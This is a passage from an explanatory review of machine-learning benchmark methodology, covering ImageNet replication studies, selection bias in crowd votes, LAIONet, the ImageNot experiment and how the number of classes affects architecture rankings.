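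"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports a partial check in which the network ResNet-50 was trained five times, each time with a different 50,000 training images held back and the original validation images used in their place. Its top-5 accuracy was about 92.6% on the held-back images, compared with 92.5% on the original validation set and 84.7% on the new one. The original validation images were evidently not unusually easy for this network. The check is not conclusive, since developers also tune their networks to do well on the training images. But somebody who needs only the order of the models can accept this uncertainty, because an equal drop in accuracy for every model doesn't change their order.

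Researchers don't yet know why reusing the test set so much did so little harm. They may learn too little from each test to overfit badly, since they mostly build on the results that beat the record. Or the networks may be so similar, with the same training images and style of training, that researchers have little chance of picking one that suits the test set by luck. Recht and colleagues found little evidence to favour either explanation.

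That leaves the distribution gap as their main suspected cause. Images that workers disagreed about were also harder for the models. On MatchedFrequency images that 40% to 60% of workers had selected, the models were about 20 points less accurate than on the whole set. Yet by this measure MatchedFrequency should have been no harder than ImageNet, since its average selection frequency was slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71.

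### How noisy votes made the new images harder

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) explains much of the puzzle. Asking ten workers gives only a rough estimate of the share of all workers who would tick a picture. Each estimate can be too high or too low, but matching two collections on such estimates still produces a bias if one collection has better pictures than the other.

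Suppose, as an invented example, that every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would tick it, or unclear, meaning 50% would. Of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, 900 are clear, because ImageNet's makers had already filtered them. Of 1,000 unfiltered Flickr pictures, only 200 are clear. Ten workers judge every picture, and the researcher looks at those with exactly eight ticks. A clear picture gets eight ticks about 19% of the time and an unclear one about 4% of the time.

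| | ImageNet | Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures with eight ticks | 174 | 39 |
| Unclear pictures with eight ticks | 4 | 35 |
| Measured selection frequency | 80% | 80% |
| True average selection frequency | 89% | 71% |

When the researcher replaces ImageNet pictures with Flickr pictures that have the same number of ticks, the new test set is harder. Nearly half of the Flickr pictures are unclear ones that happened to get more ticks than their clarity warranted, while almost all of the ImageNet pictures are clear ones that got slightly fewer than theirs warranted. The researcher can't detect this difference from the ticks, because the two sets have the same counts.

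More workers per picture reduce the bias without removing it. Engstrom and colleagues show this in a simple model, where the true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution on Flickr and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1.) If n workers judge each picture, the matched test set has the distribution

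n/(n + α + β) · ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Flickr

It is a mixture of what the researcher wanted and the unfiltered Flickr pool. With α = β = 2, the pool's share is 29% for ten workers and 9% for forty.

To see whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image, for all of MatchedFrequency and part of the original validation set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas the earlier votes had given the new images a small advantage. These workers selected more images of both kinds than the earlier workers had, probably because the researchers paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. Selection frequency thus depends on who is voting as well as on the image, so a threshold of 0.7 in one project may be stricter or looser than 0.7 in another.

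The bias also appears within the original votes, without a change of workers. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the ten workers and checked it against the other five, the first five had overestimated the new images' selection frequency by two to three points. Using five workers instead of ten also increased the drop in accuracy from 12 points to 14, as expected under this explanation.

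They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the new images had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Reweighting the images by the 40-worker votes cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. That figure is still somewhat biased, because 40 votes are noisy too. The jackknife, a standard correction for small samples, lowered it to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the voting process lowered it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. On the last estimate, about 70% of the drop came from how the new images had been matched to ImageNet's.

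The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but two different corrections both remove most of the drop. The rest may arise partly because some workers approve images more readily than others, which the statistical model doesn't account for. It may also arise because the original images were selected twice, first by ImageNet's makers and then by the later workers, whereas the new images were selected only by the workers. Real differences between the populations and some overfitting may also contribute.

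The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting, which was that later models lost clearly less accuracy than earlier ones. After the correction, the drop is about the same at every level of accuracy. The usual form of overfitting would make later models lose more, and there is still no sign of that. The correction changes the ranking very little, since the corrected accuracies still rise in a nearly straight line with the original ones.

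### Choosing images by their captions

In both of these collections, people looked at each picture before deciding whether to keep it. Shirali and Hardt asked what ImageNet would look like without that step. They built LAIONet from LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million web pictures with accompanying text, and selected pictures by their text alone.

A picture entered LAIONet under a class if its caption contained one of the synset's synonyms, as 21 million captions did, and was also close in meaning to the synset's name and definition. Shirali and Hardt measured this closeness with CLIP, a model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers so that related items get similar lists. The second condition matters for words like "puma", a synonym for the cougar in WordNet but usually a sportswear brand on the web. After removing pictures that fitted several classes and a few other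 unsuitable ones, they had 822,000 pictures in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Networks trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on LAIONet when every class counted equally. Weighting classes by their number of images lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points.

Wrong labels may account for part of the drop in accuracy on LAIONet, since no person had checked that the pictures showed what their captions mentioned, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Shirali and Hardt found that CLIP, which can classify pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, was only two points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet. CLIP may have an advantage on LAIONet, though, because it helped to choose the pictures. On a stricter version of LAIONet, limited to the 50 best-matching captions per class, the networks that did well on ImageNet still dropped by 7 to 10 points.

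Shirali and Hardt point instead to the variety of pictures within each class. For each class, they averaged the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of pairs of pictures. In almost two-thirds of the classes, LAIONet's pictures were significantly less alike than ImageNet's. The networks also did worse in the classes where LAIONet was more varied than ImageNet.

In their causal explanation, a class gives rise to both pictures and captions. If pictures are selected only by caption, a picture can affect its selection only through what the caption reveals. The caption "Our cat in the garden" doesn't indicate whether the cat is facing the camera or half hidden behind a flowerpot, so both photographs get in. A worker who sees the photographs may select the first and skip the second. In formal terms, the image is independent of selection given the text in LAIONet, but not in ImageNet. Selecting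 pictures by looking at them therefore narrows a class towards its typical views, even if every decision is correct.

Three experiments support this account:

- The strictness of the vote has the predicted effect. Shirali and Hardt compared two of the rebuilt ImageNet test sets with LAIONet and with ImageNet, along with a third in between. MatchedFrequency, with the lowest selection frequency, was about as varied as LAIONet. TopImages, with the highest, was closest to ImageNet.
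- Captions alone cannot explain ImageNet's choices. Other researchers had recovered the original Flickr text for about a third of the training images, and some of these texts fit many other classes better than the class the image belongs to.
- Similar captions lead to more varied pictures. When Shirali and Hardt searched LAION for the captions closest to those recovered texts, the pictures they found were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost 70% of the classes.

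The contrast is less clean than the theory suggests, because LAION-400M had already been filtered with CLIP to remove pictures that did not match their text, so a picture's content did affect whether it was included. The recovered Flickr texts may also be incomplete. But the first experiment does not depend on captions, and it fits the results from the rebuilt test sets, where stricter votes went with more uniform pictures and higher accuracy.

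Freiesleben and Zezulka count LAIONet among the datasets on which the ImageNet ranking held. The evidence is less detailed than for the rebuilt test sets, because Shirali and Hardt wanted to explain the drop in accuracy, not compare ranks. Networks first trained on the full ImageNet database lost slightly less accuracy than the others, so two networks with similar ImageNet scores could switch ranks if only one of them had been trained this way.

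### When the selection rule changes the order

A selection rule can also change the order, if the items it leaves out favour different models from the ones it keeps. This question is the subject of Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, a study of benchmarks outside image classification. Suppose a rule leaves out a share W of all test items. One model's lead over another on the full collection is then

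lead on all items = (1 − W) · lead on kept items + W · lead on excluded items

If the rule leaves out half of the items and model B is two points ahead of model A on the rest, the order reverses on the full set only if B is more than two points behind on the excluded half. Leaving out hard photographs raises every model's accuracy, but the ranking stays the same if B also beats A on those photographs.

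Li tested this on WN18RR, a benchmark in which models predict missing links between WordNet synsets. The benchmark covers only 41,105 of the 112,199 synsets that have links of the relevant kinds. Li trained six models on the larger network of synsets and compared them with and without the excluded synsets among the possible answers. One of the 15 pairs of models changed order, but this reversal disappeared either with a different metric or when the excluded synsets were counted so that rare ones had no more weight than in the benchmark.

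The risk is greater when model outputs decide which items stay. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a multiple-choice exam for language models called MMLU, leaves out the original questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. This puts the panel members at a disadvantage, because whenever one member's answer decides whether a question stays, it stays only if that member got it wrong. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by about four points, compared with only 0.4 points for a panel of 96.

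On the MMLU questions kept in MMLU-Pro, 261 of 2,775 pairs of models changed order, while random selections of the same size would have changed 16 to 39. Most of these pairs were weak models whose scores on the harder questions were close to guessing. Among models that scored at least 30%, where guessing gives 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random selections. When Li added models derived from members of the panel, 36 pairs changed order by too much to be chance. In every one, the model that fell behind descended from Llama 2, whose family had held four of the panel's eight votes. The questions were also reviewed after the panel voted, so the panel may not be the only cause.

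CLIP helped choose LAIONet's images, so a ranking on LAIONet that included CLIP would not be fair. ImageNet's ranking avoids this problem because its makers relied on human votes, and sorting Flickr results by date protected the rebuilt test sets from it too.

### Documenting the selection step

Of all the steps in building a test set with the same classes, the choice of which images to keep moves the accuracy level most. Two teams can use the same source and the same instructions, label everything correctly, and still report accuracies 14 points apart. Whoever builds such a test set should therefore publish enough detail for others to repeat the selection:

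- the source, the search terms, the dates and the sort order of the results
- the instructions to the workers, their pay and the conditions for taking part
- the number of votes per image, the rule that turned votes into decisions, and any later review by hand
- the votes themselves, including those on rejected images
- any model that helped to choose, and its relation to the models under test

Including some of the original images in the voting, as Recht and colleagues did, makes it possible to compare old and new images on the same scale. The votes mean little without that comparison. The votes used to select the new images should not also be used to show that they match the old ones. A second, independent round of votes can show this, even if it covers only a sample of the images.

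It also helps to build a strict and a lenient version of the test set from the same candidate images and to rank the models on both. If two models keep their order, their ranking does not depend on how strictly the images were selected. If they swap, the researcher should first check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain, and then report which kind of image favours which model.

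## Changing classes, images and labels together: the ImageNot experiment

The rebuilt test sets and LAIONet kept ImageNet's classes, and the networks tested on them were trained on ImageNet. This leaves open whether the ranking of architectures depends on ImageNet itself. Researchers spent most of the 2010s designing networks to score well on this one dataset, so a different dataset might have led them to different designs. Salaudeen and Hardt asked how different from ImageNet a dataset could have been and still have supported much the same series of models. They then built ImageNot, a dataset on the scale of ImageNet but with different classes, different images and no human labels, and trained well-known ImageNet architectures on it from random weights.

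The architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. The first version of the study (April 2024) compared six architectures, and the revised version (December 2025) compared nine.

### From web captions to 1,000 classes

The pictures come from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion web images with captions. Salaudeen and Hardt chose the classes in eight steps:

1. List every WordNet noun synset that occurs in the captions.
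2. Remove ImageNet's own synsets and their synonyms.
3. Remove synsets with too few pairs of image and caption.
4. Find the smallest part of the WordNet hierarchy that contains all the remaining synsets, and keep only the ones at the ends of its branches.
5. Remove synsets that a text classifier flags as "not safe for work".
6. Discard captions that mention more than one of the classes.
7. Compare the captions with each synset's gloss, and remove synsets whose best captions have an average similarity below 0.82.
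8. Rank the remaining synsets by this similarity and keep the top 1,000.

For each class, they then took the 1,000 images whose captions best matched it.

The similarity scores come from RoBERTa, a language model that turns a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If u is the embedding of a caption and v that of a gloss, then

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The average in the finished dataset is 0.91. Salaudeen and Hardt set the cut-off at 0.82 because a higher one would have left too few classes with enough images. The cut-off therefore reflects how much material was available, and nobody checked what share of wrong labels it lets through.

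Step 4 has the same effect as ImageNet's rule that no class may be an ancestor of another, but it doesn't force the classes to be specific. If no kind of lamp had enough pictures, "lamp" itself would be at the end of its branch and could become a class. Step 6 removes a picture that fits two classes only if its caption names both. A photograph of a harp next to a sofa stays in if its caption mentions only the harp.

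Salaudeen and Hardt call the classes arbitrary, which is true in relation to ImageNet. But the classes are not a random sample of nouns, because each had to be common on the web and have captions that resemble its dictionary definition.

### Why a text-only model chose the images

Salaudeen and Hardt used RoBERTa to select pictures for each class, rather than CLIP, which compares pictures with texts directly. CLIP had picked up some information about ImageNet in training, so using it might have skewed the selection toward pictures that look like ImageNet's. RoBERTa processes only text, so it can only match captions to classes, and nothing a caption leaves out can affect the selection. Shirali and Hardt call this an "information bottleneck" in their account of LAIONet.

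No person chose the pictures in ImageNot, but a vision model, CLIP, had some influence on them. LAION-5B's creators had already used CLIP to discard pictures that did not match their captions, and the revised version of the study also mentions CLIP in its account of the eighth step. Salaudeen and Hardt reply that a collection as large as LAION-5B will contain plenty of pictures unlike ImageNet's. That is probably true, but the pictures that CLIP filtered out are still missing. CLIP was not one of the ranked models, so none of them had been used to select the pictures it was tested on.

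### What ImageNot keeps and what it changes

ImageNot has more in common with ImageNet than "its scale and number of classes", which are the only similarities according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' summary of Hardt's research.

| Property | ImageNet | ImageNot | Shared or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 1,000 | 1,000 | Shared |
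| Images per class | 732 to 1,300 for training | About 1,000 | Shared |
| Balance between classes | Nearly equal | Equal | Shared |
| Type of class | WordNet nouns | WordNet nouns | Shared |
| Labels per image | One | One | Shared |
| Source of images | Web, through image search | Web, through a crawl | Shared in part |
| Synsets in the class tree | 1,860 | 1,877 | Shared |
| Links in the class tree | 1,937 | 1,899 | Shared |
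| Density of the tree | 0.00056 | 0.00054 | Shared |
| Modularity of the tree | 0.93 | 0.94 | Shared |
| Parent synsets | | 23% overlap with ImageNet | Mostly changed |
| Classes | | None from ImageNet | Changed |
| Depth in WordNet (minimum, median, maximum) | 4, 10, 17 | 2, 8, 18 | Changed |
| Who matched image to class | People looking at the image | RoBERTa comparing texts | Changed |
| Label quality | High | Unmeasured, but far noisier | Changed |

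The class tree consists of the 1,000 classes and all the broader categories above them. ImageNot has 877 of these broader categories and ImageNet has 860. Density is the number of links divided by the number there would be if every class and category were linked to every other. For ImageNot, this is 1,899/(1,877 × 1,876). Modularity, which has an upper limit of 1, measures how cleanly a network divides into groups with many links inside them and few between them.

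These figures are weaker evidence of similarity than they look. The density follows from the numbers of synsets and links, so it adds no information, and large trees with few branches at each point generally have a modularity close to 1. Almost any 1,000 nouns from the ends of WordNet's branches might give similar values for both. The depths are more informative. A typical ImageNot class is two levels higher in WordNet than a typical ImageNet class, and therefore broader. ImageNot also lacks dense clusters of near-identical classes like ImageNet's dog breeds.

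To check that the images differ as well, Salaudeen and Hardt trained a classifier to tell which of the two datasets an image came from, and it was right 97% of the time. This shows that the datasets differ, but the classifier may have relied mostly on their different classes. A network that can recognize dogs can assign every spaniel to ImageNet without using any difference in how people chose or photographed the images. The 97% accuracy therefore doesn't measure how different the datasets would look if they had the same classes.

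### Two slips in the description of the datasets

The first version of the study contradicts itself about the variety of pictures within a class. Salaudeen and Hardt write that ImageNot's classes are more diverse than ImageNet's, then write the opposite in the next sentence. The first statement is almost certainly correct, because broader classes should contain more varied pictures, and they write a little later that pictures in the same class tend to be more alike in ImageNet. Shirali and Hardt found the same difference between ImageNet and LAIONet, which also relied on captions.

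The labels "within" and "between" classes on the two similarity graphs are probably swapped. The "within" graph includes a curve that compares ImageNot pictures with ImageNet pictures, although the two datasets have no class in common.

Salaudeen and Hardt also write that ImageNet has 147 dog categories, but the 2012 version used in their comparison has 120 dog breeds. The higher number probably belongs to the full ImageNet database. So does the 99.7% label precision they quote, which comes from a 2009 check of 80 synsets, before the 1,000-class version existed. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* lists wrong labels, overlapping class definitions and duplicate images in the 1,000-class version. The overall contrast with ImageNot still holds, since ImageNet has a large cluster of dogs on either count and people did check its labels.

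### The architectures and the tuning rules

Salaudeen and Hardt looked for architectures that marked a clear change in design and had been influential, judging influence by availability in popular software libraries. The six in the first version are AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152, DenseNet-161, EfficientNet V2-L and ConvNeXt-L. Each is the configuration in its family with the highest reported ImageNet accuracy. The study excludes vision transformers, a newer type of network adapted from language models, because it covers only architectures developed to improve ImageNet accuracy.

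These networks do not readily train on ImageNot with their ImageNet settings, so each needed some tuning. To avoid tuning towards the expected order, Salaudeen and Hardt set four rules in advance:

- The experimenter may tune only the learning rate, the schedule that changes it during training, and the weight decay.
- All architectures share one set of candidate values.
- Every architecture gets the same number of runs, with the same maximum length.
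- The set of values may grow only if some architecture fails to train.

In the first version, each architecture had four runs on ImageNot, with learning rates of 0.5, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0001 and everything else fixed. Salaudeen and Hardt name this very small search as the main limitation of their study, since some networks may have ended up well below their best. The rules also leave room for judgement, because Salaudeen and Hardt had to decide which networks had not trained sufficiently, and they added settings for those by hand after looking at the training curves.

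A shared setting can also suit one architecture better than another, as it did with the optimisers for language models. The fixed settings for ImageNot happen to resemble the public ImageNet recipe for EfficientNet V2-L, the most accurate of the networks on ImageNet. The weight decay is the same (0.00002), the schedule is of the same type, and the recipe's learning rate of 0.5 is one of the four options for ImageNot. The recipe for ConvNeXt-L, the next most accurate, uses a learning rate of 0.001, which is not among those options. The settings may therefore have helped EfficientNet V2-L stay ahead of ConvNeXt-L on ImageNot. Testing this would require searching a wider range of settings for both networks.

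The ImageNet side of the comparison did not follow the rules. Salaudeen and Hardt took the reference ranking from public checkpoints, whose developers had trained them with their own recipes for 90 to 600 passes through the data. The recipes for the two newest networks included label smoothing and data augmentation (random changes to the training images), but the first version of the study used neither on ImageNot.

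The training method thus changed along with the dataset. This makes the preserved order more impressive, because the newer designs stayed ahead without the newer training methods, but it also makes the size of the improvements harder to interpret. Part of the newer networks' lead on ImageNet may come from their training, and if so, a similar lead on ImageNot is partly a coincidence.

### The same order at a lower accuracy

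All nine architectures in the revised version ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. AlexNet was the least accurate on both datasets, with about 40% on ImageNot and 57% on ImageNet. EfficientNet V2-L was the most accurate, with about 60% on ImageNot and 85% on ImageNet. Guessing would give 0.1% on either dataset.

Salaudeen and Hardt report that the size of the improvements also carried over, measured as relative improvement over AlexNet. Other measures, calculated here from the same rounded accuracies, agree less well.

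| EfficientNet V2-L compared with AlexNet | ImageNet | ImageNot |
|---|---|---|
| Relative improvement | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Lead in percentage points | 28 | 20 |
| Share of AlexNet's errors removed | 65% | 33% |

The last measure is probably the least fair to ImageNot. If many test labels are wrong, many of the errors are ones that no architecture can remove. Relative improvement is affected less, because wrong labels that are spread at random lower all accuracies by about the same factor. Relative improvement is a reasonable choice for this comparison, but the lead in percentage points shows how many more pictures a new architecture will get right, and that lead was about 30% smaller on ImageNot.

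The networks between these two extremes also kept their relative positions. In the first version, a straight line fitted to the six pairs of accuracies had a slope of 0.46 and an adjusted R² of 0.98, so ImageNet accuracy accounted for nearly all the variation in ImageNot accuracy. But a high R² is easy to get with so few networks and such a wide range of quality.

The identical order should be read with the same caution. Nine unrelated scores would fall into one particular order only once in 362,880 tries, but nobody expected ImageNot to put AlexNet ahead of networks from ten years later. A more realistic baseline is to guess that newer networks are better. For the six architectures in the first version, this guess matches the ImageNet order in 13 of the 15 pairs. The two exceptions are ResNet-152 with DenseNet-161, and EfficientNet V2-L with ConvNeXt-L. In both pairs, the older network is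 more accurate on ImageNet and on ImageNot.

Salaudeen and Hardt name these two pairs as examples of architectures with very similar ImageNet accuracies. If the order within each pair were random on ImageNot, both pairs would still match their ImageNet order a quarter of the time. In one pair, the shared settings may also have favoured the winner. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that large improvements carry over to a very different dataset, but much weaker evidence that small ones do.

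Repeated training runs would have helped with the close pairs, but Salaudeen and Hardt report them only for CIFAR-10. ImageNot has 100 test images per class, or 100,000 in all, so the 95% margin of error from the choice of test images is only about 0.3 percentage points for each accuracy. This margin excludes variation between training runs with different seeds.

### Training and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10

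Salaudeen and Hardt also trained the architectures from scratch on CIFAR-10. Its 60,000 images are small, so training takes little compute, and they gave each architecture 24 tuning runs and then three restarts. The accuracies ranged only from 89% to 95%. ConvNeXt-L scored slightly higher than EfficientNet V2-L, which reverses their ImageNet order, but their error bars overlap.

Salaudeen and Hardt count this ranking as preserved up to error. That is fair if the claim is only that CIFAR-10 does not contradict ImageNet. But overlapping error bars are just as compatible with a real reversal, so we can conclude only that this experiment cannot separate the two networks.

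In a second set of experiments, Salaudeen and Hardt compared ImageNet and ImageNot as sources of pretrained weights for CIFAR-10. They started each architecture once from its ImageNet weights and once from its ImageNot weights, then either fine-tuned all the weights or trained only the last layer.

After full fine-tuning, architectures that were more accurate on ImageNet still tended to do better on CIFAR-10, whichever dataset they were pretrained on. Some networks changed rank, but only where their error bars overlapped, and the results of the most accurate networks varied considerably between runs. When only the last layer was trained on CIFAR-10, an architecture's ImageNot accuracy still predicted well how useful its ImageNot features would be.

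Pretraining on ImageNot worked less well than pretraining on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt describe ImageNot's features as noticeably noisier and suspect that its noisy labels are the cause. There are at least two other possible causes. The ImageNet weights came from much better-tuned training runs. The classes may also matter. CIFAR-10 includes dogs, cats, birds and ships, and ImageNet contains many kinds of each, while ImageNot leaves out every ImageNet class by design. Pretraining on 120 dog breeds should help a network recognise dogs. One could isolate the effect of label noise by adding wrong labels to ImageNet and repeating the pretraining.

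The ranking of architectures thus changed less than the usefulness of the weights. A dataset can be good enough for comparing architectures but a poor choice for pretraining networks that others will fine-tune.

### Distorted test images

Salaudeen and Hardt also applied 17 transformations to the test images and averaged each network's accuracy over all of them. These included blurring, rotation, cropping, changing the contrast, converting to grey, inverting the colours, turning the image upside down and leaving it unchanged. Accuracy fell for every network, but the average ranking stayed the same, both for networks trained and tested on ImageNet and for those trained and tested on ImageNot.

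Under individual transformations, the networks' order was less stable on ImageNot than on ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt attribute this to the limited tuning. The narrower range of scores may also contribute, since networks with similar scores swap places more easily.

This test adds less to the argument than training on ImageNot does, because the distorted pictures are still the same pictures of the same classes, and shared images are the first confound that ImageNot was meant to remove. An average over 17 transformations can also hide ranking reversals that matter to a particular user, such as a reversal under blur for someone whose camera often produces blurred pictures.

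### How much a preserved order can prove

The milestone architectures ranked in the same order on ImageNot even though its classes, selection method and label quality all differed from ImageNet's, so a dataset does not have to match ImageNet in any of these to produce that order. ImageNot does not show whether the order would hold if the properties it shares with ImageNet changed, for example with 20 classes, 50 images per class, some classes far larger than others, or labels that are not nouns. Freiesleben and Zezulka define robustness as stability under changes to a particular factor, and by that definition an experiment cannot show robustness to a factor it holds constant.

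Some of these constant properties may well be important. Among the networks that Kornblith, Shlens and Le trained from scratch, the ImageNet order held fairly well on the larger datasets but mostly not on the small ones. ImageNot, with about a million images, is also large. Scale alone can't be sufficient, since the order also did not hold on a set of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. In both ImageNet and ImageNot, but not in the X-ray dataset, the task is to name many kinds of things in ordinary web pictures. For future work, Salaudeen and Hardt suggest replacing the WordNet nouns with classes based on other attributes of a picture or on the relationships between the things in it.

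The ImageNot paper also concludes that if ImageNot had been the benchmark of the 2010s, it could have led to the same improvements. The experiment supports only part of this, by showing that each milestone would have counted as an advance on ImageNot once somebody had built it. But all the architectures in the study succeeded on ImageNet. Researchers also tried many designs that did poorly there, and abandoned them. Some of those might have ranked very differently on ImageNot, and researchers using it might have pursued them instead. Testing this would require training a sample of rejected designs on both datasets, and few were ever published.

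In day-to-day work, researchers also use benchmarks to measure much smaller differences than those between milestone models. They are usually judging a change to an existing network that affects accuracy by a point or less, and hundreds of such decisions were made between AlexNet and ConvNeXt. A version of the experiment could test whether such small differences transfer by taking, say, ten variants of ResNet-152 that are within two points of each other on ImageNet and training each several times on both datasets.

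Salaudeen and Hardt limit their claim to the development of architectures. They do not extend it to the use of benchmark scores to measure what a model can do, and they leave open how closely a benchmark has to resemble real-world images. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt adds that the stable rankings of the ImageNet era do not carry over to benchmarks that rank language models by combining many tasks. On popular benchmarks of this kind, adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the best ones.

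Anyone who wants to repeat or extend the experiment will have to rebuild the dataset. Salaudeen and Hardt published the class names, the procedure and the code, but not the images or their web addresses, because another researcher had found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION has since released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which omits links to potentially illegal material and is almost as large. A new ImageNot made from it would have somewhat different pictures, so the first step would be to train the original architectures on it and check that they still rank in the same order.

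## Number of classes and their place in the WordNet hierarchy

ImageNot replaced all of ImageNet's classes but kept their number at 1,000. Most practical tasks need far fewer; a system that inspects concrete for cracks, for example, has two. Class lists also differ in how finely they divide things. Distinguishing a hundred dog breeds is a very different task from distinguishing a hundred unrelated objects. The number of classes can greatly change the ranking of architectures, at least among networks that need the same amount of computing. There is less evidence about the effect of the hierarchy, because researchers have mostly measured how well a single network learns from finer or coarser classes, not how several networks rank.

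### Five hundred networks with the same computing budget

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, drew 500 architectures at random from a broad family called AnyNetX and trained each from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. Each network has a fixed first part (the stem), a body of four stages that does most of the computing, and a last layer. Each stage is a row of identical blocks and has four settings: depth (the number of blocks, up to 16), width (the number of features each block computes, up to 1,024), and two that control how a block divides its work.

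Tuggener and colleagues drew these numbers at random and kept only networks that needed about 360 to 400 million operations per picture, about a thirtieth of what ResNet-152 needs. No network could therefore rank higher by being bigger, whereas the milestone networks in the ImageNot comparison differ enormously in how much computation they need. Training was simple and short, with ten passes through ImageNet and 20 or 30 through the other datasets.

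The table gives Spearman's rho between the networks' errors on each dataset and their errors on ImageNet. The last column instead uses a smaller version of ImageNet with about as many classes as the dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Images | Rho with ImageNet | Rho with the closest ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Beetles in a museum collection | 291 | 63,000 | 0.967 | 0.950 |
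| HAM10000 | Skin lesions | 7 | 10,000 | 0.517 | 0.608 |
| MLC2008 | Coral reefs | 9 | 43,000 | 0.476 | 0.811 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny pictures of common objects | 100 | 60,000 | 0.476 | 0.595 |
| Concrete | Concrete with or without cracks | 2 | 40,000 | 0.001 | 0.106 |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny pictures of common objects | 10 | 60,000 | −0.104 | 0.450 |
| Natural | Outdoor scenes | 6 | 25,000 | −0.380 | 0.186 |
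| Powerline | Scenes with or without power lines | 2 | 8,000 | −0.436 | 0.294 |
| Average | | | | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The ImageNet ranking of architectures held almost perfectly for beetles and partly reversed for power lines. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that for Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-10, choosing an architecture by its ImageNet score is worse than choosing at random. The CIFAR-10 correlation of −0.104 supports this only weakly, but the correlations for Powerline and Natural are clearly negative. The correlation for Concrete means little, because all the networks had errors below 0.5% and so differed too little to rank meaningfully.

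The number of classes cannot be the only cause of these differences, because HAM10000, with seven classes, has a correlation of 0.52, while Natural, with six, has a correlation of −0.38.

### ImageNet with 100, 10, 5 and 2 classes

The eight datasets also differ in subject, size and resolution. To isolate the effect of the number of classes, Tuggener and colleagues made ImageNet-100, ImageNet-10, ImageNet-5 and ImageNet-2 from randomly chosen ImageNet classes and trained all 500 networks again on each. The networks ranked in nearly the same order on ImageNet-100 as on full ImageNet. The agreement weakened with fewer classes and had almost disappeared on ImageNet-2.

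They also compared each of the eight datasets with the ImageNet subset that had the closest number of classes, for example Powerline with ImageNet-2. This raised the average correlation from 0.19 to 0.50. (The paper gives 0.507, but its eight figures average slightly less.) The gain came mostly from Powerline, Natural, CIFAR-10 and MLC2008, while the correlation for Insects fell slightly. Even after matching, the correlations for Powerline and Natural are too low to help much in choosing a network.

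Chance probably explains part of the weaker correlations on the smallest subsets. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so a test on two classes has 100 images, and a single image changes a network's score by one percentage point. But this noise pulls correlations towards zero, so it cannot explain why the smaller subsets agreed better with other datasets than full ImageNet did.

A more serious weakness is that each subset is a single random draw. ImageNet-2 is one pair of classes, and the networks might rank differently on husky versus malamute than on husky versus harp.

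### Separating class count from dataset size

Deleting classes also deletes images, because

total images = number of classes × images per class

ImageNet-10 has about 13,000 training images, while ImageNet has 1.28 million, so the change in ranking could be due to the smaller dataset. This is plausible because the ImageNet ranking mostly did not hold when Kornblith, Shlens and Le trained networks from scratch on small datasets.

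As a control, Tuggener and colleagues built ImageNet-1000-10, which keeps all 1,000 classes but only ten images of each, for a total of 10,000 images, about as many as ImageNet-10. They trained the 500 networks on it and compared their ranking with the rankings on CIFAR-10, Natural and Powerline. The rankings agreed somewhat better than with full ImageNet, but much worse than with ImageNet-10. Most of the gain from the subsets seems to come from having fewer classes.

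A drawback of this control is that ten images are very few for learning a class from scratch. The networks may all have performed badly, and differences between bad networks are a poor basis for a ranking. A better control would keep all 1.28 million images and merge the classes into a few broad ones. Researchers have merged ImageNet's classes this way, but for a different purpose.

### How class count affects the best depth and width

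Tuggener and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' depth and width. They summed each over a network's four stages and correlated the two totals with the network's error. A negative correlation means that deeper or wider networks tended to make fewer errors.

| Correlation with error | Full ImageNet | ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-5 | ImageNet-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total depth | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
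| Total width | −0.51 | −0.56 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.18 |

Greater depth helped a little and greater width helped a lot with 1,000 classes, but with five or two classes, greater depth did harm and width mattered much less. Because all the networks take the same amount of compute to run, those with more blocks generally have to be narrower. The best networks on ImageNet had at least ten blocks in total, while the best on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten.

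The experiment doesn't test whether a network needs many features side by side to tell 1,000 classes apart but only a few to tell two apart, though this is plausible. It does rule out overfitting as the reason depth did harm. Overfit networks would have done well on the training images and badly on the test images, but on Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 the deeper networks did worse on both.

Class count alone does not explain the result on CIFAR-100. Depth clearly hurt performance there but made no difference on ImageNet-100, which has the same number of classes. The most obvious difference between the two datasets is resolution, since CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The last three stages of an AnyNetX network each halve the image's width and height, so the final stage works on a grid of at most four by four cells.

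### Why CIFAR-10 follows ImageNet in other studies
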